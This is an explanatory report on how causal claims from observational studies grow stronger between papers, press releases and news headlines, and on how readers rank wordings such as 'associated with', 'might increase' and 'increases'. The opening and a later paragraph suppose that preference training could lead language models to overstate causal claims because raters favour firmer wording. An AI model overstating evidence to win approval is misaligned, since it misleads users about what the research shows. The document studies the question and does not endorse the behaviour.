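# How lay readers accept causal claims from correlational evidence, and whether preference training rewards language models for making them

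## Correlation, causation and how strongly a claim is worded

Two things are correlated when they tend to occur together, whereas one causes the other when changing it would change the other. If people who drink coffee fall ill more often than people who drink none, that is a correlation whether or not coffee harms anyone. News about food, medicines and behaviour often starts from a correlation, and a reader who mistakes it for causation may give up something harmless or pay for a remedy that does nothing.

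How ordinary readers interpret such news may also matter for language models, the kind of program behind chat assistants. Preference training adjusts a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Raters typically see two answers to the same request and say which is better. If they tend to prefer a firm causal claim to a weaker one that fits the evidence, training on their choices could teach models to overstate causes. Researchers know a good deal about how people read headlines but much less about whether preference training has this effect.

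### Why two things go together

In an observational study, investigators record what people do and what happens to them without assigning anyone to a treatment. The US National Library of Medicine's definition, which Wang and Yu (2025) adopt in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, allows participants to receive treatments that the investigators did not assign. In a randomised trial, investigators assign treatments by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment.

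The difference matters because of confounders. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, making them correlate. In an invented example, researchers survey 1,000 people who drink coffee and 1,000 who don't. Among the coffee drinkers, 600 smoke, compared with 200 of the abstainers. An illness affects 10% of smokers and 2% of nonsmokers, whether or not they drink coffee.

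| | Smokers who fall ill | Non-smokers who fall ill | Everyone who falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 coffee drinkers | 60 of 600 (10%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 68 (6.8%) |
| 1,000 abstainers | 20 of 200 (10%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 36 (3.6%) |

Coffee drinkers fall ill nearly twice as often as people who don't drink it, even though coffee doesn't cause the illness. The gap disappears among smokers alone and among non-smokers alone. But researchers who never asked about smoking have only the last column, and they could not tell from it that coffee is harmless.

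Now suppose the researchers toss a coin for each of the same 2,000 people to decide who drinks coffee. About 400 of the 800 smokers end up in each group. Each group then has about 52 cases (40 among its smokers, 12 among the rest), so the illness rate is about 5.2% in both. The researchers did not need to know that smoking mattered, because random assignment balances both measured and unmeasured factors on average.

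Real data can look a lot like the invented table. Narita, Saito and colleagues (2018), in *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, followed about 87,000 Japanese adults for an average of 17 years. Among men, 76.9% of those who drank five or more cups of coffee a day smoked, compared with 43.4% of those who drank none. When the researchers adjusted only for age and place of residence, the heavy coffee drinkers had a hazard ratio for lung cancer of 1.88, meaning they developed it at 1.88 times the rate of men who drank none. When the researchers also adjusted for smoking, the ratio fell to 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, which easily includes no difference.

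One association remained after every adjustment. Small cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer closely linked to smoking, was still about three and a half times as common among the heaviest coffee drinkers. Narita and colleagues suspect that smoking explains this result too, since about 92% of the men with this cancer had smoked heavily, but they do not rule out chance or an effect of coffee itself. Adjustment removes a confounder only as well as researchers have measured it, and one questionnaire measures a lifetime's smoking only roughly.

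A correlation can also arise because causation runs backwards. An early stage of the invented illness might make people tired, and they might drink more coffee as a result. Narita and colleagues repeated their analysis without cancers diagnosed in the first five years, to check whether cancers undetected at the start of the study had distorted the results. The new results were in the same direction.

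Chance can also produce a correlation. If coffee drinkers and abstainers really had the same risk, a gap as wide as 68 cases against 36 would appear in little more than one study in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the table above. In a study with 100 people in each group, the same percentages would give about seven cases against four, a difference that chance often produces. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, cite an earlier finding that later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, failed to confirm around half of the correlations behind causal claims in the media.

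### When observational evidence is enough

Readers are sometimes right to accept a causal claim that rests on observational evidence. Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke for decades, yet the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is overwhelming.

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, a reprint of a 1959 paper, addressed the objection that some unknown trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. They answered that no one had found or even suggested a trait that could explain so large an excess risk among cigarette smokers, since it would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as cigarettes were.

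The larger a correlation is, the stronger a confounder must be to explain it. In the coffee example, smoking multiplies the risk of illness by five. If coffee drinkers fell ill ten times as often as abstainers, smoking could not explain the whole gap. Even if every coffee drinker smoked and no abstainer did, the rates would be 10% and 2%, which is only a fivefold difference. Explaining a tenfold gap would take a confounder with a stronger effect than smoking. The gap in the example is less than twofold, which an ordinary confounder can produce.

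The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal or whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) reviews these viewpoints, which include the strength of the association, its recurrence in studies of different kinds, the order of events in time, and whether the disease becomes rarer when people stop the suspected habit. Hill did not mean them as a checklist, and some have proved more useful than others. He gave weight to the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, but Shimonovich and colleagues warn that confounding can easily produce such a gradient.

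The Japanese data support the warning. Before adjustment for smoking, men's hazard ratio for lung cancer rose with each step in coffee consumption (1.07, 1.27, 1.54 and 1.88), as it would in a dose-response relationship. The share of smokers also rose with each step, and after adjustment the hazard ratios were 0.95, 1.05, 1.02 and 1.14.

Observational findings have also been badly wrong. According to the news site Silicon Canals, analyses of the Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen therapy after the menopause to lower cardiovascular risk, but randomised trials later showed the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. GRADE, a widely used method for rating medical evidence, reflects both the successes and failures of observational research. Its users typically start randomised trials at high certainty and other studies at low certainty, then raise the rating of the other studies if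 the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

Evidence for a cause accumulates gradually, and a careful writer can word the conclusion to match its strength. For example, according to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, the advisory committee to the US Surgeon General drew on more than 7,000 articles and concluded in January 1964 that cigarette smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men and a probable cause in women, for whom it had less data.

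### Seven steps of claim strength

Claim strength is how firmly a writer states that one thing causes another. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) devised a seven-step scale to score it, so that newspapers could be compared with scientific papers, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They illustrated the scale with wine and cancer. The version below uses coffee.

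| Step | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | The text does not say how coffee and the illness relate |
| 2 | No relation | Drinking coffee is not associated with the illness |
| 3 | Correlational | Drinking coffee is associated with the illness |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Drinking coffee is linked to the illness |
| 5 | Conditional causal | Drinking coffee might increase the risk of the illness |
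| 6 | Can cause | Drinking coffee can increase the risk of the illness |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | Drinking coffee increases the risk of the illness |

In the invented example, the sentence at step 3 is true and the one at step 7 is false, although both might appear above the same numbers.

Sumner and colleagues scored the strongest statement they found in each text. They looked at the title and first two sentences of press releases and news stories, because news writers put their main claim first, and at the abstract and discussion of papers. A press release titled "Coffee increases risk of illness" therefore scores 7 even if its opening sentence uses the weaker word "linked".

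The order of the middle steps is open to argument because the scale combines the relation a sentence describes with the confidence it expresses. "Associated with" reports a pattern without expressing doubt, while "might increase" describes a causal relation but includes "might", a hedge that weakens the claim. Neither is obviously stronger, and readers don't consistently rank one above the other. In a later study, Bratton and colleagues, who worked with several of the same researchers, therefore drew a single line, with "can cause" and plain causal statements above it and "might", "may", "could", "linked to" and "associated with" below. Wang and Yu put the line in the same place when they trained a program to sort the conclusions of more than 80,000 observational studies.

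Any such scale scores words by rule and doesn't measure how people interpret them. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) had 48 reviewers, most with training in epidemiology, judge how strongly phrases in medical papers implied a cause. The reviewers disagreed widely. Over half found at least some causal implication in the word "association", which is at the lowest positive step of the scale above.

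### Two yardsticks for overstatement

A causal overstatement is a causal claim stronger than its evidence supports. Researchers have used two different proxies for that evidence when counting overstatements.

Sumner and colleagues compared each press release with the original paper. If the paper put coffee at step 3 and the press release put it at step 5, they counted the press release as exaggerated. This meant they did not have to judge the science itself, which they said they could not do across every discipline. But if a paper's claim was already exaggerated, a press release that matched it counted as accurate, so they thought their counts were probably too low. They also recognized that a paper's claim might be too cautious, in which case a press release could be counted as exaggerated when its firmer wording was justified.

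The alternative is to judge a claim by the study's design. A plain causal claim from an observational study then counts as overstated no matter who made it first. The same press release can be overstated by one standard but not by the other, as three versions of the coffee story show.

| Observational paper | Press release | Judged against the paper | Judged against the design |
|---|---|---|---|
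| "associated with" | "might increase" | Overstated | Acceptable |
| "associated with" | "increases" | Overstated | Overstated |
| "increases" | "increases" | Acceptable | Overstated |

The verdicts in the last column follow the line that Bratton and colleagues drew. The situation in the bottom row is common. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the observational papers in their sample already made causal claims. Because they wanted to know what press offices added, they left those papers out and measured overstatement only in the remaining 98 of 168 press releases. Their figures therefore combine the two yardsticks and aren't directly comparable with those of Sumner and colleagues.

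Isch, Dörr and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), relied on study design alone. They looked for causal language in the titles and abstracts of 194,631 social science articles with cross-sectional designs, in which researchers measure everything at a single point in time. The strictest version of the standard is easier to defend for cross-sectional data, because such data often can't even show which of two things came first.

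Many medical journals, including *JAMA*, restrict causal language to randomised trials, but researchers dispute whether this rule should apply to all observational research. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024), in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies in Medical Journals*, argue that causal interpretations of a well-conducted observational study may be possible when strong assumptions hold, and that such a study may be the only practical source of information. Feeney, Islam and Kurth, in *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, argue that researchers who seek a cause should say so openly and state their causal question, methods and required assumptions. Haber and colleagues object that banning causal words pushes authors into euphemism, so readers cannot tell what they meant to claim.

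The dispute affects how to interpret any count of overstatements. Suppose a new observational study of smokers appears under the headline "Smoking causes lung cancer". A coder who judges only by study design will mark the headline as overstated, even though it is true. The mark means only that this study could not have established the claim by itself. A reader who believes the headline may be relying on decades of other research, so it would be wrong to treat that reader as fooled.

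## How causal claims grow between the paper, the press release and the news

A finding often reaches the public in stronger words than the researchers used. For example, researchers studying women with a history of gestational diabetes (diabetes that begins in pregnancy) wrote that a healthy diet "was related to" a lower risk of later high blood pressure. The press office changed this to "may reduce the risk". *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the official journal of the German Medical Association, then said in a website headline that diet can help prevent high blood pressure. On the seven-step scale of claim strength, the three versions are at steps 3, 5 and 6.

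*Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) compared 176 headlines from that website with the papers behind them. Not every claim grew stronger at each step. In a story about ear infections, the researchers wrote "associated with", the press office turned this into a plain causal claim about breastfeeding, and the German headline writer softened it to "could prevent". In a story about fresh fruit and heart disease, both the researchers and the press office kept to "associated", and "prevents" first appeared in the news headline. Later in the article, the journalist pointed out that people who ate more fruit were also better off in other ways, which is a likely confounder.

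A claim can therefore gain or lose strength at any stage. Several research teams have studied where claims gain the most strength and whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news.

### Causal claims in the papers themselves

If claims are judged by study design, much of the overstatement is in the paper before a press officer sees it. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the observational papers in their sample made causal claims. Wang and Yu, who used a program to sort conclusions, put the share at 31%. The figures may differ because Bratton and colleagues took the strongest claim anywhere in the abstract or discussion, while the program covered only the concluding part of the abstract. According to a count that appears in Marginal Revolution, the share in cross-sectional social science articles has averaged 46% since 1980.

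Wang and Yu (2026) analysed more than 90,000 abstracts for the published version of their study, *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* They report that causal language is more common among less experienced authors, in smaller teams and in papers with a man as last author (usually the senior researcher in biomedicine). It is also more common in countries that score high on "uncertainty avoidance", a measure of how strongly a society prefers certainty to ambiguity.

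In the earlier version of the analysis, Wang and Yu adjusted for the journal, the year, the type of study and more than 700 subject terms. The odds of a causal conclusion were then about 1.8 times as high in papers from Italy as in papers from the United States. The difference by the last author's gender was tiny. If 31% of papers with a woman as last author had a causal conclusion, the model would predict about 32% for papers with a man as last author. The first author's gender made no detectable difference.

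These results are also correlations. Wang and Yu suggest that members of large teams persuade each other to use more cautious wording, but they did not observe any teams at work. They also did not measure how strong the evidence was in each paper, so some groups of authors may have used causal language more often because they had better evidence for it. Authors did take some account of their methods, as they were least likely to draw causal conclusions from cross-sectional studies and most likely to do so from studies that followed people over time.

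### From the paper to the press release

Most later work builds on a study by Sumner and colleagues, who collected all 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went beyond the paper, claims about humans drawn from animal research, and causal claims drawn from correlations.

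Of the releases, 182 described correlational results. In 60 of these (33%), the main claim was more strongly causal than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion.

Journalists covered 95 of the 182 releases, in 261 stories. When the release went beyond the paper, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release stayed within the paper's wording. Overstated stories were therefore about four and a half times as common when the release was overstated. Sumner and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 51. The odds ratio is larger because it compares 81 against 19 (odds of about 4.3) with 18 against 82 (odds of about 0.2).

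Overstated releases led to 92 stories, and 81% of those (about 75) were also overstated. The other releases led to 169 stories, and 18% of those (about 30) were overstated. So roughly seven in ten overstated stories followed a release that had already gone beyond the paper. In the rest, the stronger claim first appeared in the news.

Sumner and colleagues held scientists responsible for most of the overstatement, because scientists usually help to draft the university's press release about their work and approve it before it goes out. The team did not want readers to shift the blame from journalists to press officers. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases had exaggerated.

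Much the same team then examined 534 press releases from eight scientific journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). A replication by Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) sampled press releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, from the same 20 universities as the first study. All three studies compared claims with those in the original paper.

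| Source of press releases | Releases on correlational results that went beyond the paper | News overstated when the release was | News overstated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 UK universities, 2011 | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% |
| Eight journals, 2011 | 21% of 164 | 80% | 26% |
| The same 20 universities, 2014 and 2015 | 27% of 154 | 82% | 16% |

Scientists tend to be less involved in journals' press releases than in universities', so the lower rate for journals is surprising if one expects their involvement to restrain press officers. Sumner and colleagues suspect that universities compete harder for attention, while journalists routinely check the leading journals anyway.

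The result for advice did not replicate. In 2011, stories were much more likely to contain exaggerated advice if the press release did. Bratton, Adams and colleagues found no such link in the later sample. There, 49% of stories contained exaggerated advice when the release did and 60% when it did not. They think that advice is hard to code. If researchers link chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a sensible reminder not to eat too much of it, the coding rules treat the reminder as exaggeration. The result for causal claims did replicate, even though the same method could produce a different answer the second time, as it did for advice.

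### Why matching words do not prove influence

The gap between 81% and 18% is itself a correlation, and Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that overstated releases cause overstated news. Some papers may be easy to read as causal. A press officer and a journalist might each read a paper on chocolate and heart disease and write that chocolate protects the heart, even if the journalist never saw the press release. The paper's topic would then be a confounder, and correcting the release would not change the news.

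There is good evidence that journalists read the releases. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, went back to the same 668 British stories and found that 64% repeated a quote from the press release. But a journalist who read a release may still have chosen a verb such as "boosts" independently, and the finished article would look the same as if they had copied it.

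A better test is to see how the news changes when press releases change. Researchers have compared the news before and after press offices became more careful, and have also run a randomised trial.

### What happened when press releases became more careful

Because the 2014 findings drew wide attention from press officers, Bratton and colleagues compared press releases from the six months after publication with those from the same months a year earlier. They removed references to the year from every text so that coders would not know which period it came from. They counted an overstatement only if it went beyond what the paper itself claimed.

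The share of overstated releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. The share of overstated news stories fell from 30% to 20%, but this change was not statistically significant.

At first sight, the weak result for news seems to count against the idea that journalists take their claims from press releases. Bratton and colleagues answer with a short calculation. Suppose that an overstated release leads to overstated news 70% of the time, that any other release does so 15% of the time, and that journalists are equally likely to cover both. The expected share of overstated news is then:

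- in 2014, 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72%, or about 30%
- in 2015, 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87%, or about 22%

A fall of 15 percentage points among releases should therefore produce a fall of only about 8 points in the news, because some journalists tone down overstated releases and others overstate careful ones. The 322 stories came from only 98 press releases, so the study was too small to detect a change of that size reliably.

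The expected figures are close to the observed 30% and 20%, but a close match was likely because the values of 70% and 15% used in the calculation are rounded from figures for the same news stories it is supposed to explain. The match shows only that the result for news is compatible with an influence of press releases, not that the influence exists.

It is also uncertain why the press releases changed. Press officers may have responded to the research, but other people were criticising health news at the time, and press offices change staff. Chance could also explain some of the change, since the confidence intervals were wide (16% to 45% for 2014 and 6% to 25% for 2015). When researchers recounted the 2011 releases using only distinctions that readers make, the rate was 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. These results do not independently confirm the 2019 replication, because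 the two studies share most of their press releases.

All these percentages exclude the 70 press releases whose papers already made causal claims. If the press offices repeated those claims, all 70 releases overstated what the study designs could support, compared with only about 20 of the other 98. On that assumption, more than half of all the releases were overstated, and in over three-quarters of those cases the causal claim came from the paper.

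### A randomised trial of press releases

In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested the influence of press releases directly. Nine UK press offices at journals, universities and research funders sent the researchers health-related releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each of 312 releases to one of four groups.

For 64 releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence. Headlines and main claims about observational studies would use phrases such as "may increase" or "is associated with", while those about experiments could state a cause directly. For 79 releases, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show causation. For an observational study, this was a caveat, for example that the design "does not allow us to conclude that drinking wine caused the increased cancer risk".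 Another 80 releases received both kinds of suggestion. The remaining 89 were controls, for which they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

The team then collected 2,257 news stories from print, online and broadcast media. The coders did not know which group a story's press release belonged to. They judged claims against the study's design, so a strong claim about an experiment counted as matching the evidence.

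Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups the researchers randomly assigned, even if a press office ignored the suggestions. An as-treated analysis compares press releases by what they contained when journalists received them, regardless of group.

| Share of news with the feature | Intention-to-treat: suggestion planned / not planned | As-treated: feature in the release / not in the release |
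|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Statement or caveat about causation | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

All three differences in the as-treated column are statistically significant. In the intention-to-treat column, only the difference for headlines is.

The two analyses differ so much because the suggestions changed few press releases. Of the 144 releases assigned to receive new wording, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim that the researchers could adjust. That left 59 with a main claim to correct, and press offices accepted the correction in 35. Most releases in the other groups were already cautious. Among the final releases on observational studies, 91% of main claims were cautious in those assigned new wording, compared with 82% in the others, and this gap is too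 small to produce a large difference in the news.

About 40% of releases contained a caveat about causation in the groups where the researchers planned to suggest one, compared with 17% in the other groups. If journalists pass on such a caveat 20% of the time and almost never write one unprompted, this 23-point difference between releases should produce a difference of about 5 points in the news. The trial found a difference of that size, but the confidence interval includes no effect, so the randomised comparison alone cannot establish whether adding caveats to releases leads to more caveats in the news.

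The as-treated analysis is more sensitive, but it gives up the advantage of randomisation. Press offices that write carefully may also choose different studies or deal with different journalists, and either difference could confound the results. This is a serious concern for the wording of claims but less so for caveats, because the odds of a news story including a caveat were about 50 times as high when the release contained one. As with smoking and lung cancer, only a very strong confounder could explain such a large gap, and it is hard to think of one. Journalists almost never explained on their own initiative what a study's design could show.

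The significant result for headlines is less certain than it seems. When Adams and colleagues looked at the four groups separately, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence in the group where press offices received both kinds of suggestion, compared with 49% in the group that received only wording suggestions and 52% in the control group. If better wording in the release were enough to improve news headlines, both groups with wording suggestions should have done better than the control group, but only one did. The trial was too small to test such combinations properly, so the pattern may be due to chance.

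The trial and the observational studies together make it likely that journalists take some of their wording from press releases. They don't establish how much overstatement in the news would disappear if every press office changed its practice.

### What journalists and editors add

In the trial by Adams and colleagues, even when the press release for an observational study had a cautious headline, 44% of news headlines made a strong causal claim. A sub-editor rather than the reporter normally writes the headline, so it is one step further removed from the release than the rest of the story.

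Buhse and colleagues found that 45% of the 176 German headlines were stronger than the paper's conclusion, and 5% were weaker. They classed 137 headlines as plainly causal, but only 52 of these were about randomised trials. For 65 of the 137, the article itself made a weaker claim than its headline. The readers of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* are doctors, so the editors were not simplifying for people without medical training.

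In the German study by Buhse and colleagues, press releases explain less of the causal wording in news headlines than they seem to in the British studies. Of the 78 plainly causal headlines that had a corresponding press release, 32 matched the strength of the release's claim and 46 went further. Part of the difference between the studies may come from coding, because when a release contained both a strong and a weak claim, Buhse and colleagues recorded the weak one and Sumner and colleagues recorded the strong one. But even in a comparison of news headlines with press release headlines alone, the two fell into the same category just 49% of the time. Buhse and colleagues suggest that translation may also have contributed.

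A count of causal headlines depends partly on what the raters take a sentence to imply. All three raters classed "Coffee drinkers live longer" as plainly causal, but a member of the team later objected that it only describes an association, which is what the words literally mean. The researchers kept the causal rating after presenting the headline to health professionals at two conferences, where nobody questioned it.

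Journalists can also make a story more accurate. Bossema and colleagues describe a press release and several news reports that claimed creative jobs protect against Parkinson's disease. A reporter at the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* called one of the researchers on the Parkinson's study, who explained that the causation might run the other way.

Bossema and colleagues tested whether such calls generally go with more accurate news. They combined the British stories from 2011 with 185 Dutch ones and looked for quotes that did not come from the press release. Stories with a new quote overstated the paper's causal claim about as often as stories without one (27.7% and 26.4%). Of the 46 stories that quoted an independent expert, 6 overstated the claim (13%), compared with 172 of the 612 others (28%).

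This is thin evidence for the value of independent experts. If the 46 stories had been overstated as often as the rest, about 13 would have been overstated instead of 6. Bossema and colleagues also treated every story as a separate observation, although several stories often came from one press release, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than their confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.1 to 6.3). Even if the difference is real, the expert may not be the reason, because a journalist with enough time to call an independent expert also has time to read the paper. In any case, only about 7% of stories in either country quoted an independent expert.

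### Whether overstatement wins coverage

Press officers might overstate findings because they expect journalists to ignore cautious releases, but there is only weak evidence that overstated releases get more coverage. Sumner and colleagues found that 57% of releases with an overstated causal claim led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to 22 percentage points. For the journals' press releases, the figures in the 2016 study were 66% and 49%, and the interval again included zero. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%.

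None of these studies found clearly higher coverage for overstated releases, but they were too small to exclude a modest difference. In the two 2011 samples combined, 57 of 95 overstated releases (60%) received coverage, compared with 124 of 251 others (49%). A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 22 points for this 11-point difference. A Dutch replication by Schat and colleagues did find a difference. Press releases from Dutch universities that contained some form of exaggeration were 1.5 times as likely to receive coverage, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04.

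Adams and colleagues' trial also does not show whether journalists prefer strong claims. Journalists covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had planned to suggest more accurate claims. Since the releases in the two groups hardly differed in wording, their coverage would have been similar even if journalists preferred strong claims. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their actual wording, the difference in coverage was only two percentage points.

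Caveats did not seem to deter journalists. Sumner and colleagues found that, in the two 2011 samples combined, 63% of releases with a caveat about causation received coverage, compared with 47% of those without. The trial's as-treated analysis showed a similar pattern (66% and 52%), but the randomised comparison did not (53% and 56%). The caveats probably did not attract journalists. Press officers may have been more willing to include one when they expected a study to make the news.

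Bratton, Adams and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither feature appeared to affect which stories the trainees selected. They most often cited the appeal of the topic and the size of the potential audience as their reasons. Unlike working journalists, the trainees made these choices without the pressures of a newsroom.

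Overstatement seems to bring little extra coverage, so press officers may have other reasons for it. Sumner and colleagues suspect that many overstatements are unintentional. Press officers try to write short, direct sentences, and "boosts" is shorter and more direct than "is related to".

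## How readers rank the wording of headlines

The 2014 study of university press releases counted it as exaggeration when a press officer changed "is associated with" to "might increase", which is two steps higher on the seven-step scale. Several of the same researchers later tested whether readers notice this change, in four experiments reported in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017). People rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused another. They recognised plain causal claims as the strongest, but did not consistently place "might increase" above "is associated with".

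### Ratings and rankings

*How much are readers misled by headlines that imply correlational findings are causal?* (Fradera, 2017) describes a first experiment in which 71 online participants, with an average age of 27, read headlines from news stories about science, politics and sport, some in their original form and some reworded. One version of a headline said that being breastfed "makes children behave better", while others said that it "is linked to" or "is associated with" better behaviour. Participants scored each headline out of 100 for how much the first thing caused the second.

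Plain causal headlines scored 75 or more. Headlines with "linked" or "associated" each scored about 50. The pattern was the same for all three topics, and participants' level of science education made no difference.

Education may not stop readers from reading too much into correlational claims, even though science courses teach students to tell correlation from causation. Bratton (2018), in *Examining exaggerated claims in science communication*, cites earlier work by Norris, Phillips and Korpan in which undergraduates also took statements about relationships to be stronger than they were. Haber and colleagues found that even expert reviewers often read a cause into the word "association". Still, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between education levels, because dividing its 71 participants by education left small groups.

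The later experiments added "may", "might", "could" and "can". Participants treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and rated them the same as purely correlational wording or lower. They placed "can make" below "makes" but above everything else.

In the ranking task, participants ordered statements by how strongly each implied a cause. They had to choose an order even when two statements seemed equally strong, so a difference that most people see should show up clearly. Participants did not consistently rank the correlational, ambiguous and hedged wordings in any particular order. Adams and colleagues concluded that readers distinguish three categories.

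| Readers' category | Typical wording | Steps on the seven-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | "makes", "increases" | 7 |
| Can cause | "can make", "can increase" | 6 |
| Moderate cause | "might", "may", "could", "linked to", "associated with" | 3, 4 and 5 |

The bottom row combines wordings that scientists have good reason to distinguish. Bratton's test for a correlational statement is whether it means the same when the two things swap places. If coffee is associated with an illness, the illness is associated with coffee. "Coffee might increase the risk of the illness" fails the test, because the reversed sentence makes a different claim, that the illness might make people drink coffee. So a writer who replaces "associated with" with "might increase" goes from describing a pattern to proposing that one thing causes the other. Many readers won't notice the change, because they already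 took "associated with" to be partly about causes.

### What a score of 50 means

Taken literally, a headline with "associated with" leaves open whether breastfeeding changes children's behaviour. A participant who read it that way would have had trouble expressing this as a number and might have settled on 50, the middle of the scale. Another might have chosen 50 because they took the headline to mean that breastfeeding was a probable cause, or one of several causes.

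An average of 50 can also hide disagreement. If half the participants scored a headline at 20 and half at 80, the average would be 50 although nobody thought the claim was moderate. Half the readers of such a headline would take away a strong causal message.

*Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* includes a preliminary study that helps with the problem of the midpoint. In it, 44 people rated whether statements about an unnamed X and Y expressed a causal relation, on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement (−3) to strong agreement (+3), with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. From the ratings, the researchers classed "X co-occurs with Y" as neutral, "X is associated with Y" as weakly causal, and "X leads to Y" and "X causes Y" as strongly causal.

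If people had taken "associated with" to imply nothing about causes, its result should have been neutral, like that of "co-occurs with". Participants also couldn't have relied on knowledge of the topic, because there wasn't one. The scores of about 50 in the headline experiment therefore probably reflect some causal interpretation as well as indecision. Gershman and Ullman (2023) also found that people infer causes from "associated with" in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*.

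### Would the categories hold outside the experiment?

Participants who rate or rank several headlines can compare the wordings directly, while someone reading the news usually sees only one. Comparison makes differences easier to spot, yet participants still did not distinguish "might" from "associated with", so news readers probably don't either. But a reader who sees "makes" alone may not find it as strong as the participants did.

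A newer study, *Communicating research findings* (Stovitz, Shrier and colleagues, 2026), showed each participant just one of five linking terms. Many readers perceived no major difference in causal meaning between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects". On the seven-step scale, "increased with" is correlational, "predicts" is ambiguous and "affects" is plainly causal, so these readers missed even the distinction that was clearest in the headline experiments.

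The two results may be compatible. Stovitz and colleagues always put the linking term after a clear, simple description of the results, and readers may have drawn their conclusion before they reached the term. A headline normally comes first, with no description before it, so the headline experiments are a better guide to how people read headlines. The newer result may apply more to the last line of a summary. Stovitz and colleagues also used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) and only three topics, and they warn against generalising beyond them.

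Adams and colleagues asked how much breastfeeding causes good behaviour, which suggests that it causes some and may also have raised the scores for "linked" and "associated". People who skim a headline may not think about causation at all unless someone asks. The first sample was young, and older readers of health news may interpret the words differently.

The experiments also presented headlines without their articles. Petroc Sumner, a psychologist who worked on them, argues in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2022) that the headline matters a great deal even when an accurate article follows, because what people read first affects how they interpret the rest, and many never reach the end. He disagrees with scientists and press officers who have told his team that a headline can be simplistic if the text below explains the finding properly. His argument is a reason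 to study headlines, but experiments with headlines alone cannot show how much a good article corrects a bad headline.

Like the participants in the ranking task, raters compare alternatives side by side. If they interpret wording as these participants did, they should notice the difference between "increases" and "is associated with", but often miss the difference between "might increase" and "is associated with". Their choices would then teach a model little about the second difference, which scientists care about. This is an inference from headlines to AI answers. Adams and colleagues also asked participants which wording was more causal, not which they preferred, so the results don't show whether raters would reward the stronger claim.

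### Recounting the 2011 press releases

Adams and colleagues used the readers' categories to recount the exaggerations in the 2011 university press releases. The share of releases on correlational results that made a stronger causal claim than the paper fell from 33% in the original count to 19% in the recount (95% confidence interval 14% to 25%). If the recount covered the same 182 releases, about 25 of the original 60 exaggerations no longer counted as such.

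They disappeared because the new rule counts only moves between categories that readers distinguish, whereas the original rule counted any move up the seven steps.

| Paper | Press release | Seven-step scale | Readers' categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "associated with" | "linked to" | Overstated | Acceptable |
| "associated with" | "might increase" | Overstated | Acceptable |
| "associated with" | "can increase" | Overstated | Overstated |
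| "might increase" | "increases" | Overstated | Overstated |

Merging steps can never raise the count, since every move that counts on the shorter scale also counted on the longer one. The fall to 19% therefore shows how many of the original exaggerations were small moves among the middle steps, not that press offices became more careful. In the story about diet after gestational diabetes, the press office stayed within one reader category when it changed "was related to" to "may reduce the risk", but the German headline writer moved into a stronger one by choosing "can help prevent".

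In the recount, the rate for news stories was 32%, with an interval from 24% to 41%. This was about a fifth lower than the roughly 40% calculated from the original counts, while the rate for press releases fell by more than two-fifths. Press officers may have made more small changes, such as from "associated" to "might", and journalists may more often have changed the wording to a plain causal claim. The intervals are too wide to be sure.

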